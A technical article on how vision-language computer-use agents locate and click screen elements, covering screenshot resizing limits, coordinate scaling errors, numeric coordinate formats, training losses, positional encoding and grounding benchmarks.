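Anthropic and OpenAI raised their limits considerably in 2026. The table shows what happens to a 4K screenshot and the 24-pixel icon under the published rules. The last column gives the side of the square of screen that each token represents, which is the square root of the screen's area divided by the number of tokens.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Icon width, pixels | Tokens | Screen square per token, pixels |
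|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 1365 × 768 | 8.5 | 910 | 95 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 2048 × 1152 | 12.8 | 2,304 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 3840 × 2160 | 24 | 8,160 | 32 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 9.1 | 1,560 | 73 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 16.1 | 4,784 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, ultra high | Not published | Not known | 2,240 | 61 |

The counts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are numbers of patches before OpenAI applies its 1.2 billing multiplier. The count for GPT-5.1 is the billed number, which may not match the number of vectors inside the model.

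In 2025, Anthropic shrank any image that had a long side over 1,568 pixels or used more than about 1,600 tokens. Anthropic's *Vision* now gives limits of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for older ones. Each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels.

OpenAI's models can now accept screenshots larger than 4K at full size. GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, accepts at most 2,048 pixels on the long side. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced an "original" setting that preserves up to 10.24 million pixels, according to OpenAI's *Computer use*. That is enough for a 4K screenshot but not for the largest screens in ScreenSpot-Pro, which are 5120 by 2880 pixels. For the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra, the same setting preserves images of up to 30,000 patches, which is enough for those screens because a 5120 by 2880 screenshot needs 14,400.

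Google sets a number of tokens per image instead of a size in pixels. Google's *Media resolution* lists four levels, from 280 to 2,240 tokens, and recommends the highest for computer use. The default is 1,120, so a developer who doesn't change the setting gives Gemini half the recommended number of tokens. The numbers are the same for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

These limits help explain some of the scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, but not all. GPT-5.2 receives images 50% wider than GPT-5.1 does, which may well have contributed to its higher score in OpenAI's figures. According to an earlier version of Google's guide, Gemini 2.5 already used about 2,048 tokens per image with a feature called "Pan & Scan". The maximum for Gemini 3 is only slightly higher, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored far better than its predecessor. The companies don't say which image settings they used for these tests, but training probably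 accounts for most of Google's improvement.

Developers can use screenshots smaller than the maximum, and OpenAI reports strong results at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900 pixels. If an agent has its own virtual machine, the developer can set the display to one of these sizes. The software then draws the icon at 24 pixels and nothing shrinks it afterwards, though fewer controls fit on the screen. If the agent works on a person's own 4K monitor, the person would have to change the display settings.

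### Clicking in the wrong coordinate frame

Shrinking a screenshot also means scaling the model's coordinates back up, as in the earlier example of a 1512 by 982 pixel screen. This step can go wrong in several ways, and on a 4K screen a mistake can send clicks much further off target.

Suppose the icon's centre is at (3000, 1200) on the 4K screen, and an older Claude model receives the screenshot at 1456 by 819 pixels. The correct answer in the small image is (1138, 455). To convert this back to screen coordinates, the program must multiply both numbers by 3840/1456, or about 2.64. The table shows the results of three mistakes.

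| What the program does | Where it clicks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scales by 3840/1456 | (3001, 1200) | Hits the icon |
| Doesn't scale | (1138, 455) | 1,862 pixels too far left, 745 too high |
| Assumes the long side was 1568 pixels | (2787, 1114) | 213 pixels too far left, 86 too high |
| Uses the padded height, 840 pixels | (3001, 1170) | 30 pixels too high |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make because 1568 pixels is the documented limit for the long side, but Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit usually takes effect first. An image of 1568 by 882 pixels would need 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, which is over the limit of 1,568. The error in the last row comes from padding and, though small, is enough to miss a 24-pixel icon. Claude adds empty pixels at the right and bottom until each side is a multiple of 28, so 819 becomes 840.

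Scaling errors of this kind make clicks land too far towards the top left, and the error grows with distance from that corner. When the cause is lost detail, the click usually just misses the target. A correct scaling factor fixes the first problem completely but can't restore lost detail.

Benchmark harnesses need the same conversion. Jahin and Parvez had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 answers when they tested Claude Sonnet on ScreenSpot-Pro. They also list 1,568 pixels as the limit for Anthropic's models in general, although Claude Opus 4.7 accepts 2,576. If they shrank the screenshots for Opus 4.7 to the lower limit, its score understates what it can do.

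In May 2026, Anthropic called the mismatch between the two coordinate frames the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Its newer computer-use toolset no longer shrinks screenshots silently. Anthropic says the server rejects screenshots that are too large, so the developer sees an error message instead of misplaced clicks. The program must still resize the screenshots and scale the coordinates itself, and on a Retina Mac it may also have to halve them.

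## Writing a screen position as text

After a model locates the right button, it has to output the button's position as text. Most models write the coordinates in ordinary digits, each a separate token. For the point (612, 96), the model outputs "6", "1" and "2", then a comma, then "9" and "6".

### Pixels or a fixed scale

Some models give positions in pixels of the image they receive, while others use normalised coordinates. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL uses pixels, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a scale from 0 to 1000. The InternVL models use the same scale, according to *LookAnything* (2026). Model families also differ in whether the horizontal or vertical coordinate comes first.

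The fixed scale loses very little precision. On a 3840 by 2160 pixel screen, one step is 3.84 pixels horizontally and 2.16 vertically. An icon centred at (3000, 1200) becomes (781, 556), which converts back to (2999, 1201). Rounding moves a click on this screen by at most about 2 pixels, and the centre of a 24-pixel icon is 12 pixels from each edge.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAMI*, nevertheless blame rounding for errors in which the model identifies the right target but clicks beside it. They also write that these errors can reach tens or even hundreds of pixels. Rounding can't produce misses that large, so most of the error must arise before the model chooses a number.

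The choice of notation can still make training easier or harder. *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs* (2024) compared decimals between 0 and 1 with whole numbers and chose whole numbers, which took up to three tokens per coordinate, while decimals took up to six. Microsoft's *Phi-Ground Tech Report* also uses whole numbers, on a scale of 1000, because the leading "0." carries no information and the range stays the same on every screen.

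Microsoft also tried adding 1,000 new tokens to the vocabulary, one for each value on the scale. After five million training examples, the best version with these tokens scored 83.2% on an internal test, compared with 88.9% for plain digits. The new tokens started untrained, whereas the model had already trained on many examples of digits in text. *PhysMoE* (2026) encodes both coordinates of a point in a single token.

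Rounding does far less damage than the scale mix-ups described earlier. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) gives an example from a medical test in which none of the 9,630 questions specified a scale. The boxes that Qwen3.5-9B drew overlapped the correct ones by 1.0% on average when the researchers read its numbers as pixels, and by 13.1% when they read them on the 0 to 1000 scale. Models trained for the task scored above 70%, so Qwen3.5-9B was weak on either scale, but the wrong one made it look almost incapable.

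### Training on tokens, not distances

During training, the model sees the correct answer and adjusts its weights to make each token of that answer more probable. The standard measure of error is cross-entropy:

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid \text{image, instruction, } x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here xₜ is the correct token at step t. The formula contains only the probability of the correct token, so its value is the same whether the rest of the probability went to a nearby number or a distant one.

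Suppose the correct horizontal coordinate is 499 on the 0 to 1000 scale, and the model assigns equal probability to 499 and one other number. The table shows the resulting error on a 3840-pixel-wide screen for three choices of the other number. The last column is explained below.

| Other number | Distance from 499, pixels | Cross-entropy | Added distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
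| 409 | 346 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| 399 | 384 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

A click at 499 or 500 would usually hit the same button, although the two numbers share no digit. The numbers 409 and 499 differ in only one digit but are probably on different parts of the window. Cross-entropy is the same for both pairs.

Several researchers have added a penalty for distance. *PanoGrounder* (2025), a system that locates objects in panoramic images, multiplies the probability of each possible digit by its distance from the correct digit and adds up the results:

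$$D=\omega\sum_{x=0}^{9}P(x)\,\lvert X-x\rvert$$

X is the correct digit, P(x) is the probability of digit x, and ω is a weight, set to 1 in the table. The term penalises the split between 499 and 409 much more than the split between 499 and 500, as it should. But it works on one digit at a time, so it treats 500 and 399 the same, because 5 and 3 are equally far from 4. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach and gives nearby digits partial credit, so if the answer is 5, a 4 earns more than a 2.

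Microsoft's experiments suggest that this mismatch matters mainly when training data is scarce. With 50,000 examples, partial credit for nearby digits raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 from 52.3% to 60.1%. With a million examples and larger batches, accuracy was 84.2% without partial credit and 84.3% with the best version of it. Giving less weight to the tens and units digits produced a similar pattern. Weighting digits more heavily than other tokens ruined the output format, and accuracy fell to 15.5% or lower.

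The Microsoft researchers suggest that a model with enough data learns the important digits first anyway, because the hundreds digit is more predictable than the units digit, where small labelling errors add noise. This is plausible, but ScreenSpot-V2 has large targets, so the results don't rule out a benefit from distance-based training on dense professional screens. Reinforcement learning also avoids the mismatch, by rewarding the click instead of the digits.

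The digits also differ in how well a model's uncertainty about them distinguishes wrong clicks from correct ones. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) measured this uncertainty as the entropy of each digit, which is 0 when the model is certain and about 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. They then calculated AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average across the agents was 0.82 for the hundreds digit, 0.77 for the tens and 0.65 for the units.

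Two clicks by the open agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show how uncertainty about the units digit differs from uncertainty about the hundreds digit. For the first click, the model gave one hundreds digit a high probability but spread its probability almost evenly across the ten units digits, and the click was correct. For the second, it gave one units digit a high probability but split its probability among about five hundreds digits, and the click missed. When asked directly, the model gave each click a 98% probability of being correct.

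Li and colleagues combine the digits into one confidence score, weighting the hundreds digit 100 times as heavily as the units digit. The score achieved an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 on ScreenSpot-Pro for the three agents they studied most closely. An agent could use such a score to decide when to look again before clicking. Most of the benefit comes from using only the coordinate digits, since weighting them by place added just 0.02 to the AUROC on average. The lower digits still matter for small targets. When EvoCUA-8B had chosen the right hundreds digit, the tens digit best predicted whether the click would hit.

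### How the model represents position

A model needs positional encoding to write the correct coordinates for an icon, because the icon looks the same on the left of the screen as on the right, and attention by itself ignores the order of tokens.

Most current language models use a rotary version. Attention compares a vector from one token, the query, with a vector from another, the key. Rotary encoding splits both vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it around the origin. For a token at position m, pair j turns by the angle

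$$m\,\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=b^{-2j/d}$$

where d is the length of the vector and b is a constant, often 10,000. Because the query and the key both turn, the effect on their comparison depends only on how far apart the two tokens are.

The pairs turn at different speeds, a little like the hands of a clock. The fastest turns by one radian per position, which separates neighbours clearly but repeats after about six positions. In a vector of 128 numbers, the slowest takes about 54,000 positions to make a full turn and gives only a rough location.

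A screenshot has two dimensions, so one position number per token isn't enough. Qwen2.5-VL gives each visual token three numbers, for time (used in video), row and column, and each number controls the rotation of a different share of the pairs. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that the three numbers are equal for text, so the method reduces to ordinary rotary encoding.

*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises how Qwen2.5-VL divides the pairs. The model assigns the fast-rotating pairs to time, the middle ones to rows and the slow ones to columns, so it represents horizontal and vertical positions differently. The paper proposes assigning pairs to time, rows and columns in turn, and the Qwen3-VL team independently arrived at nearly the same design.

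Assigning the pairs in turn made little difference on screens. Wang and colleagues trained models from a language model and a separate image encoder. Their accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 26.8% with a single running position number, 29.2% with separate rows and columns, and 29.4% with the pairs assigned in turn. But *Qwen-3D* found that an uneven division harmed the ability to locate objects in three-dimensional scenes.

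Screens larger than those in the training data cause a further problem. Suppose a model was trained on screenshots up to 1920 pixels wide, and each visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The training screenshots then have at most 60 columns of tokens, but a screenshot 3840 pixels wide has 120. The last 60 columns have column numbers, and therefore rotation angles, that never occurred in training.

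If the model writes pixel coordinates, it also has to write horizontal values above 1920, which it never learned to connect with a position. Normalised coordinates avoid these unfamiliar numbers, but the model must then take the screenshot's width into account, because the same column has different coordinates on screens of different widths. Column 30, for example, begins at 500 on the smaller screen and at 250 on the larger one.

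Some evidence suggests that models lose position information after the image encoder has captured it, as they turn it into text. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) showed three open models scatter plots with up to 16 points and asked for the coordinates. LLaMA-3.2 listed 91% correctly on the simplest plots but only 20% on crowded ones. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal vectors. The probes recovered every position from the image encoders of all three models, even when the model had written the wrong coordinates.

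In LLaVA-OneVision, the probes' accuracy fell sharply inside the language model and did not recover. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The plots were also much simpler than a toolbar, with whole-number positions on an eight-by-eight grid, so the experiment doesn't show that an encoder preserves the exact position of a tiny icon.

### Correcting the digits and adding a ruler

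The shuffling experiment described in the previous section found that Qwen2.5-VL falls back on a few favourite locations when it loses position information. Tao and colleagues used this finding to build a correction called Vision-PE Shuffle Guidance (VPSG), which needs no further training. The model processes the screenshot once normally and three times with the positions shuffled. Digits that remain probable after shuffling probably reflect habit, so VPSG makes them less likely:

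$$\text{score}(v)=\log p_{\text{normal}}(v)-\alpha_t\,\overline{\log p_{\text{shuffled}}(v)}$$

The bar denotes the average over the three shuffled runs. The correction applies only to digits, not to commas or brackets. Its strength α is 0.55 for the first digit of each coordinate, 0.22 for the second, and 0.09 for the third, because an error in the first digit moves the click furthest.

In one example, the target was at (659, 857). The model answered (1024, 512), and (1024, 356) with shuffled positions, while VPSG produced the correct point. The model may tend to output 1024 and 512 because these powers of two appear often in writing about computers and images.

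VPSG's average gains on ScreenSpot-Pro were small. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 11.6% to 13.3%, while the time per target rose from 3.6 to 5.3 seconds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 19.1% and time from 4.2 to 5.5 seconds. Applying the correction at the same strength to every digit made the larger model slightly less accurate than with no correction. Position failures could still be common despite these small gains, because removing a bias can't restore missing information about where the target is.

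RULER tokens, the main proposal by Wang and colleagues, supply that information directly. The program inserts a short series of numbers before the image, such as 0, 224, 448 and 672. Each number is the pixel coordinate of a row or column of patches and shares that row or column's positional encoding. To write the coordinate 612, the model can find the ruler token just before the target, copy its value, 448, and add 164.

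This approach relies on language models' existing skill at finding a matching earlier token and copying from it. The model then has at most 224 pixels left to add on any screen, because there is one ruler token for every eight patches of 28 pixels. The design uses pixels so that the same ruler works in both directions. Patches are square, so a step of one patch is the same number of pixels across and down, whereas it would otherwise mean different amounts on a wide screen. The ruler adds less than 1% to the number of tokens on large displays.

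On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.2% after additional training with a ruler and 34.6% after the same training without one, a gain of 2.6 points. In the models trained without Qwen2.5-VL as a starting point, the ruler added 2.7 points, raising the score from 29.4% to 32.1%. Wang and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 31.1% to 37.2%, but this is a less fair comparison because the lower score belongs to another model, UGround-V1-7B.

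On ScreenSpot-V2 the gains were only 0.8 and 1.1 points, which fits the idea that a ruler helps most on screens larger than those in training. Even with a ruler, the model missed more than six in ten targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its additional training used only websites, so some of those errors probably came from unfamiliarity with professional software.

### The same places in words and in numbers

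A model that gives the wrong coordinates for an object may still be able to identify where the object is. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) tested this with 200 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled images. Each question named an object and listed the nine cells of a three-by-three grid as numbered options. The model had to reply with the number of the cell that contained the object.

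Only the description of the options changed. For a 640-by-426-pixel photograph, one option was written as "middle-right" in English, (533, 213) in pixels and (833, 500) in normalised coordinates. The prompts stated the scale and the direction of each axis, and the pixel prompt also gave the image size. Guessing would score 11.1%.

| Model | English, % | Normalised, % | Pixels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
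| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 19.0 | 13.5 |

The two Qwen models scored almost the same when the options were written in English, but the older one led by 39 points when they were in pixels, and the newer one led by 54.5 points when they were in normalised coordinates. Each did better on the scale Alibaba had used to train it. InternVL3-2B also beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B in normalised coordinates, although it was far behind in English and in pixels. A benchmark that used only one of these scales would have given a misleading ranking.

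Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 5.0% is below chance, apparently because the model treated the normalised coordinates as pixels. For example, if the object is at pixel (533, 213), the correct normalised option is (833, 500), but the option for the top-centre cell, (500, 167), is numerically closer to the pixel position. Frontera Del Valle found that the model chose the option closest to the object's pixel coordinates in 53.0% of cases, against about 12% expected by chance. This check was made after the results were known, but the effect is large and the explanation is simple.

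Coordinates caused much less trouble in the question. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to choose which of six objects was at a given position, it scored 96.0% when the position was in English words and 92.5% when it was in pixels, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Replying with a number wasn't the problem either. In a separate test with coloured squares, replacing colour words with numbered labels for the same words lowered the model's score by about one point, while describing the colours as angles on a colour wheel lowered it by about 30.

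Frontera Del Valle also tested whether the model was reading the coordinates. Adding the correct English name to each pixel option raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 20.0% to 39.0%, but the model might have read only the names. The next version gave every option a wrong name, such as "middle-left" for the pixel position of the centre. The model followed the coordinates in 16.0% of cases, the names in 25.0% and neither in 59.0%. When the options used normalised coordinates instead, it followed the coordinates in 45.0% of cases and the names in 14.0%. Qwen3-VL-4B therefore used normalised coordinates but made little use of pixel coordinates.

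This mispaired-name test did not predict accuracy in other formats. The model had rarely followed grid references such as A1 or positions in percentages when they were paired with the wrong name, so Frontera Del Valle expected both formats to score below 20.0%. They scored 31.0% and 23.0%, respectively.

The penalty was smaller or absent in the study's only two commercial models, which are larger than the three open models in the table (2 to 7 billion parameters). Gemini scored 94.5% in English and 15.5 points lower in pixels, or 11.1 points lower counting only answers the scoring program could parse. GPT-4o showed no significant gap, though it scored poorly in every format.

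The results also apply only indirectly to computer use. The images were photographs, the cells were far larger than buttons, and the models chose among coordinates instead of writing their own. A grounding model normally trains on the format it later uses, so its penalty should be smaller. The experiment still gives developers a good reason to request coordinates on the scale a model learned and let the program convert them. Converting the answer correctly afterwards won't help if the model misinterpreted the scale in the prompt.

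## Choosing the wrong element and missing the right one

An agent that fails to click Align Right may have mistaken another button for it, or it may have identified the correct button and clicked just outside it. Point-in-box accuracy counts both errors as misses. A larger image or finer coordinates should help with a near miss, but they won't help a model that doesn't know what the icons mean.

The position of a click doesn't always show whether a model chose the wrong element or missed the right one. A model that clicks Justify instead of Align Right may have confused the two buttons, or it may have aimed at Align Right and landed two pixels past its right edge. Tian and colleagues count region errors and pixel errors separately for PixelOne. Other researchers vary the type of target, the wording of the instruction or the target's position, and measure how accuracy changes.

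### Text and icon targets

Models still find text much more easily than icons. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, give separate scores for text and icons in the six software categories of ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows the simple average across categories. Every model could zoom in on the area around its first guess and try again.

| Model | Text, % | Icons, % | Difference |
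|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.4 | 40.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.1 | 53.3 | 35.8 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 82.9 | 49.7 | 33.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 86.9 | 63.8 | 23.1 |

The two Qwen models are general-purpose, while MAI-UI and GUI-Owl specialise in interfaces. GUI-Owl is only about 4 points better than Qwen3-VL-8B on text but 23 points better on icons. Both text and icons need an accurate click, so GUI-Owl's main advantage is probably that it recognises what more of the icons mean. Icons also tend to be smaller than lines of text, so more precise clicking could account for some of the difference. But even on the larger desktop targets of ScreenSpot-V2, Qwen3-VL-8B hits 97.9% of the text and only 87.9% of the icons.

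### The same target with different wording

Changing only the instruction is a cleaner test because the click still needs the same precision. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) did this with 390 targets on saved web pages. Direct instructions name the target, such as a "Submit" button, while relational instructions locate it relative to another element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'".

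The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models derived from it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had much more training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is a version of UI-TARS with further reinforcement learning. The last two columns show scores with the browser's zoom set to 70%.

| Model | Direct, % | Relational, % | Direct at 70% zoom, % | Relational at 70% zoom, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 | 83.6 | 40.1 |
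| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 | 84.9 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 | 89.2 | 57.8 |

UI-TARS hit 91.0% of the targets when the instruction named them, but only 35.0% of the same targets when it described where they were in relation to other elements. Poor aim can't explain the difference, because the model hit at least 56% of the targets with the first kind of instruction and missed them with the second. A template generated the relational instructions, so some may be awkward for people too, although reviewers rejected ambiguous ones. In practice, a planner would usually name the target, so an agent's accuracy should drop less than this.

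Written reasoning helped UI-TARS, reducing its loss from 63.3 points to 48.7. It made GTA1 worse on both kinds of instruction.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses of 3 to 8 points at 70% zoom to memorised positions. They saw models click where the target had been at full size. However, 70% zoom also shrinks every button to about half its original area, and smaller targets are harder to hit.

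In another version of the pages, the researchers changed the visual style and shuffled the buttons. Average accuracy hardly changed, but 698 of 4,680 predictions did, with 378 hits becoming misses and 320 misses becoming hits. A website redesign could therefore make a model miss a target it used to hit, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

The researchers also fine-tuned UI-TARS on up to 25,000 altered examples, and its accuracy fell. Their method trained only 0.042% of the parameters, so training more of them might give a different result. The same amount of ordinary interface data also made the model worse, which suggests the method caused the drop more than the examples did.

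Some models clicked the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it. Others chose the right element, naming it in their reasoning, but then gave coordinates far from it.

### Pairs of questions about the same screen

GUI-Primitives, by Jahin and Parvez, consists of 497 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair use the same screenshot and landmark but have different correct answers. For example, one might ask for the element to the left of the landmark and the other for the element to the right. A model that always clicks the more prominent of the two elements gets one question right and the other wrong.

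Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 models, with only 31.3% on all 994 questions and 32.4% on 185 that people had checked. The human annotators chose the correct candidate 96.9% of the time, but their task was easier because they only had to pick between two candidates they were shown.

The next table shows where the clicks landed, averaged over all the models. The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers contained no usable coordinates.

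| Relation | Correct candidate, % | Other candidate, % | Neither, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second in a list | 31.1 | 6.8 | 60.3 |
| Above or below | 16.1 | 1.7 | 79.2 |
| Left or right | 14.8 | 1.6 | 83.2 |
| Visible or partly hidden | 6.1 | 4.9 | 88.1 |
| Inside or outside | 3.2 | 2.6 | 91.9 |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1 | 0.7 | 92.4 |
| Same row or same column | 4.7 | 1.7 | 92.5 |

Clicks that landed on a candidate usually landed on the correct one. On the checked questions, 60 of Opus 4.7's 62 clicks on a candidate were correct, as were 54 of GPT-5's 57. Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from not locating the candidates and that the models generally understand the relation. The exceptions are the "inside or outside" and "visible or partly hidden" questions, where the models chose little better than chance. All the screens for those two relations were artificially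 drawn.

This conclusion probably overestimates the models, because a click outside both candidates may still be on a wrong element. Clicks on or close to the landmark made up 28% of Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. In about a quarter of the pairs they failed, both models clicked almost the same place for both questions, so the relation in the instruction made little difference to where they clicked.

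The benchmark also has a looser score, which counts a click as correct if it is within two target diagonals of the target's centre. Seven models scored between 62% and 76% on the drawn screens by this measure, and Jahin and Parvez conclude that most errors there were slightly imprecise clicks. The measure is too generous to support that conclusion. If the target is square, the circle in which clicks count as correct has 25 times the target's area. The median target on the drawn screens covers 1.3% of the image, so the circle covers about a third of it. Llama-3.2-11B scored 62% even though it answered (0, 0) on nearly half of all the questions.

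The looser score is more informative on real screenshots, because the median target there covers only 0.05% of the image. By this measure, the same seven models scored between 3% and 23%, so at least three quarters of their clicks landed well away from the target rather than just missing it.

### Why the scores are lower than on ScreenSpot-Pro

Opus 4.7's score of 31.3% on GUI-Primitives is hard to reconcile with the 79.5% that Anthropic reports for it on ScreenSpot-Pro, even without tools. Newer models also do well on ordinary phone screenshots. *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured 97.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and an average of 94.8% for ten open models.

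The wording explains some of the difference. GUI-Primitives identifies every target by a relation, and in *GUI-Perturbed* relational wording alone lowered scores by 27 to 56 points. The instructions to the model also differ, as Jahin and Parvez asked for only the coordinates, while Anthropic lets its models reason first.

Image size matters too, but probably less. Jahin and Parvez shrank large screenshots to at most 1,500 pixels on the long side, so Opus 4.7 received about a third of the pixels it could have used. But when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 219 of the 994 questions needed rescaling. Most of the drawn screens must have been small enough already, and their targets were large, so lost detail can't explain why models missed so many of those targets.

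Another possible explanation is a remaining scaling error. Jahin and Parvez found and corrected such errors, including about 1,500 in GPT-5's ScreenSpot-Pro answers. Any that remained would do least harm near the top-left corner, and the models did best on lists, which the drawn screens place in a left sidebar. They also hit a candidate 2.7 times as often when the target was the one on the left. Jahin and Parvez suggest instead that models associate the left side with important controls. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because a scaling error should also favour targets higher up, which the results don't show, and the models tested in *GUI-Perturbed* did better on targets to the right of the landmark.

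The paper's figures for real screenshots also conflict. The main text reports essentially zero accuracy for every model, but the counts in an appendix imply about 11% for GPT-5 and Opus 4.7. The absolute scores therefore warrant caution, but the ranking is more credible because models that did better on GUI-Primitives also tended to do better on ScreenSpot-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across ten models.

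### Marking the candidates

Jahin and Parvez then drew a numbered mark on each of the two candidates and asked the model for the number of the correct one, so it no longer had to find the candidates or write coordinates. Scores rose by 35 to 57 points for three of the four models they tested.

| Model | Without marks, % | With marks, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 57 |
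| OS-Atlas-7B | 10 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 40 |

Guessing between two marks would score 50%, so only GPT-5's result is good evidence that a model could follow the relation once the candidates were marked. OS-Atlas gained 42 points but still scored only about 50%.

Opus 4.7's gain of 9 points wasn't statistically significant, and its final score was below chance. This is odd because, without marks, it had been right on 60 of the 62 occasions when it clicked a candidate. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the marks added little because Opus 4.7 already located elements in a similar way. But a below-chance score looks more like a problem with the format of the answers or with how the program read them.

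Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about the relation raised its score by only half a point, and the model often named the relation correctly before giving the wrong coordinates.

### When the model settles on a target

Lin and colleagues tried to find out when Qwen3-VL-8B chooses its target. They measured attention from the last token of the input, from which the model begins its answer, to each visual token. They averaged it over the model's 36 layers and repeated the measurement for each token of the answer. The attention weights act as shares of a total, so they have a centre and a variance:

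$$\mu_t=\sum_i a_t(i)\,p_i,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\sum_i a_t(i)\,\lVert p_i-\mu_t\rVert^2$$

Here aₜ(i) is the share of attention that visual token i receives at step t, and pᵢ is its position. Step 0 is the end of prefill. A high variance means that attention is spread over distant parts of the screen. The second measure is the distance from the centre of attention to the centre of the target, g, as a fraction of the screen's diagonal, D:

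$$d_t=\frac{\lVert \mu_t-g\rVert}{D}$$

Suppose two similar buttons are in the same row, 200 and 1,000 pixels from the left edge, and the left one is the target. If each gets half the attention, the centre of attention is at 600 pixels, the variance is 160,000 and the distance from the centre to the target is 400 pixels before dividing by the diagonal. If the target gets 95%, the centre moves to 240, the variance falls to 30,400 and the distance falls to 40. In the first case, the centre is in the empty space between the buttons, so it doesn't show which one the model is more likely to choose.

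On ScreenSpot-Pro, the variance was high at the end of prefill, fell sharply at the first decoding step and then stayed low. The distance also fell at that step for both correct and incorrect answers, but afterwards it stayed small for correct answers and much larger for incorrect ones. The pattern was the same for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a specialised model, and on two other benchmarks.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model largely chooses its target during prefill, and that decoding only refines the position. This is plausible because the model computes its representation of the screenshot once, during prefill, and reuses it for every token it generates, so any error in that representation persists.

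The attention measurements don't establish this, though. Attention is still spread over several candidates when prefill ends, so the model could be choosing at the first decoding step. Comparing correct and incorrect answers doesn't establish it either, because Lin and colleagues grouped the answers by where the final click landed. An answer that started badly but was corrected during decoding would count as correct, so the incorrect group contains only answers that decoding didn't correct.

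Attention to a region also doesn't prove that the region influenced the answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how attention is distributed and don't directly measure which target the model has selected. A stronger test would swap the internal representations of two buttons after prefill and check whether the click moved from one to the other.

EvoCUA-8B's missed click in Stata, described in the previous section, also suggests that the choice can be made later. The model was still uncertain about the hundreds digit when it wrote the coordinate, so it apparently hadn't yet selected a region of the screen.

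### Reading the screenshot twice

Lin and colleagues' remedy, Re-Prefill, needs no extra training. In an ordinary pass the screenshot comes before the instruction, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the image before it knows what to look for. Re-Prefill has it read the image again with the instruction already in place:

1. The model reads the screenshot and instruction as usual.
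2. The program selects visual tokens that received high attention. To qualify, a token's attention must be in the top fifth of all values in at least a tenth of the layers.
3. The model reads a second copy of the input, with results from the first reading placed in front. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the first three layers can use all of those results, and the other 33 can use only the instruction and the selected visual tokens.
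4. The model writes the coordinates using both versions of the image.

Re-Prefill raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.3 points, from 65.8% to 70.1%, compared with a version that already zoomed in. The three other models gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain across software categories was about 7 points on icons and 3 on text. Re-Prefill doesn't seem to help with relations between elements, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.3% on UI-Vision's spatial instructions both with and without it.

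Lin and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Version | ScreenSpot-Pro, % |
|---|---|
| No Re-Prefill | 65.8 |
| Visual tokens from the first reading repeated, no second reading | 66.0 |
| Second reading, random visual tokens selected | 69.1 |
| Second reading, all visual tokens kept | 69.4 |
| Second reading, tokens selected by attention | 70.1 |

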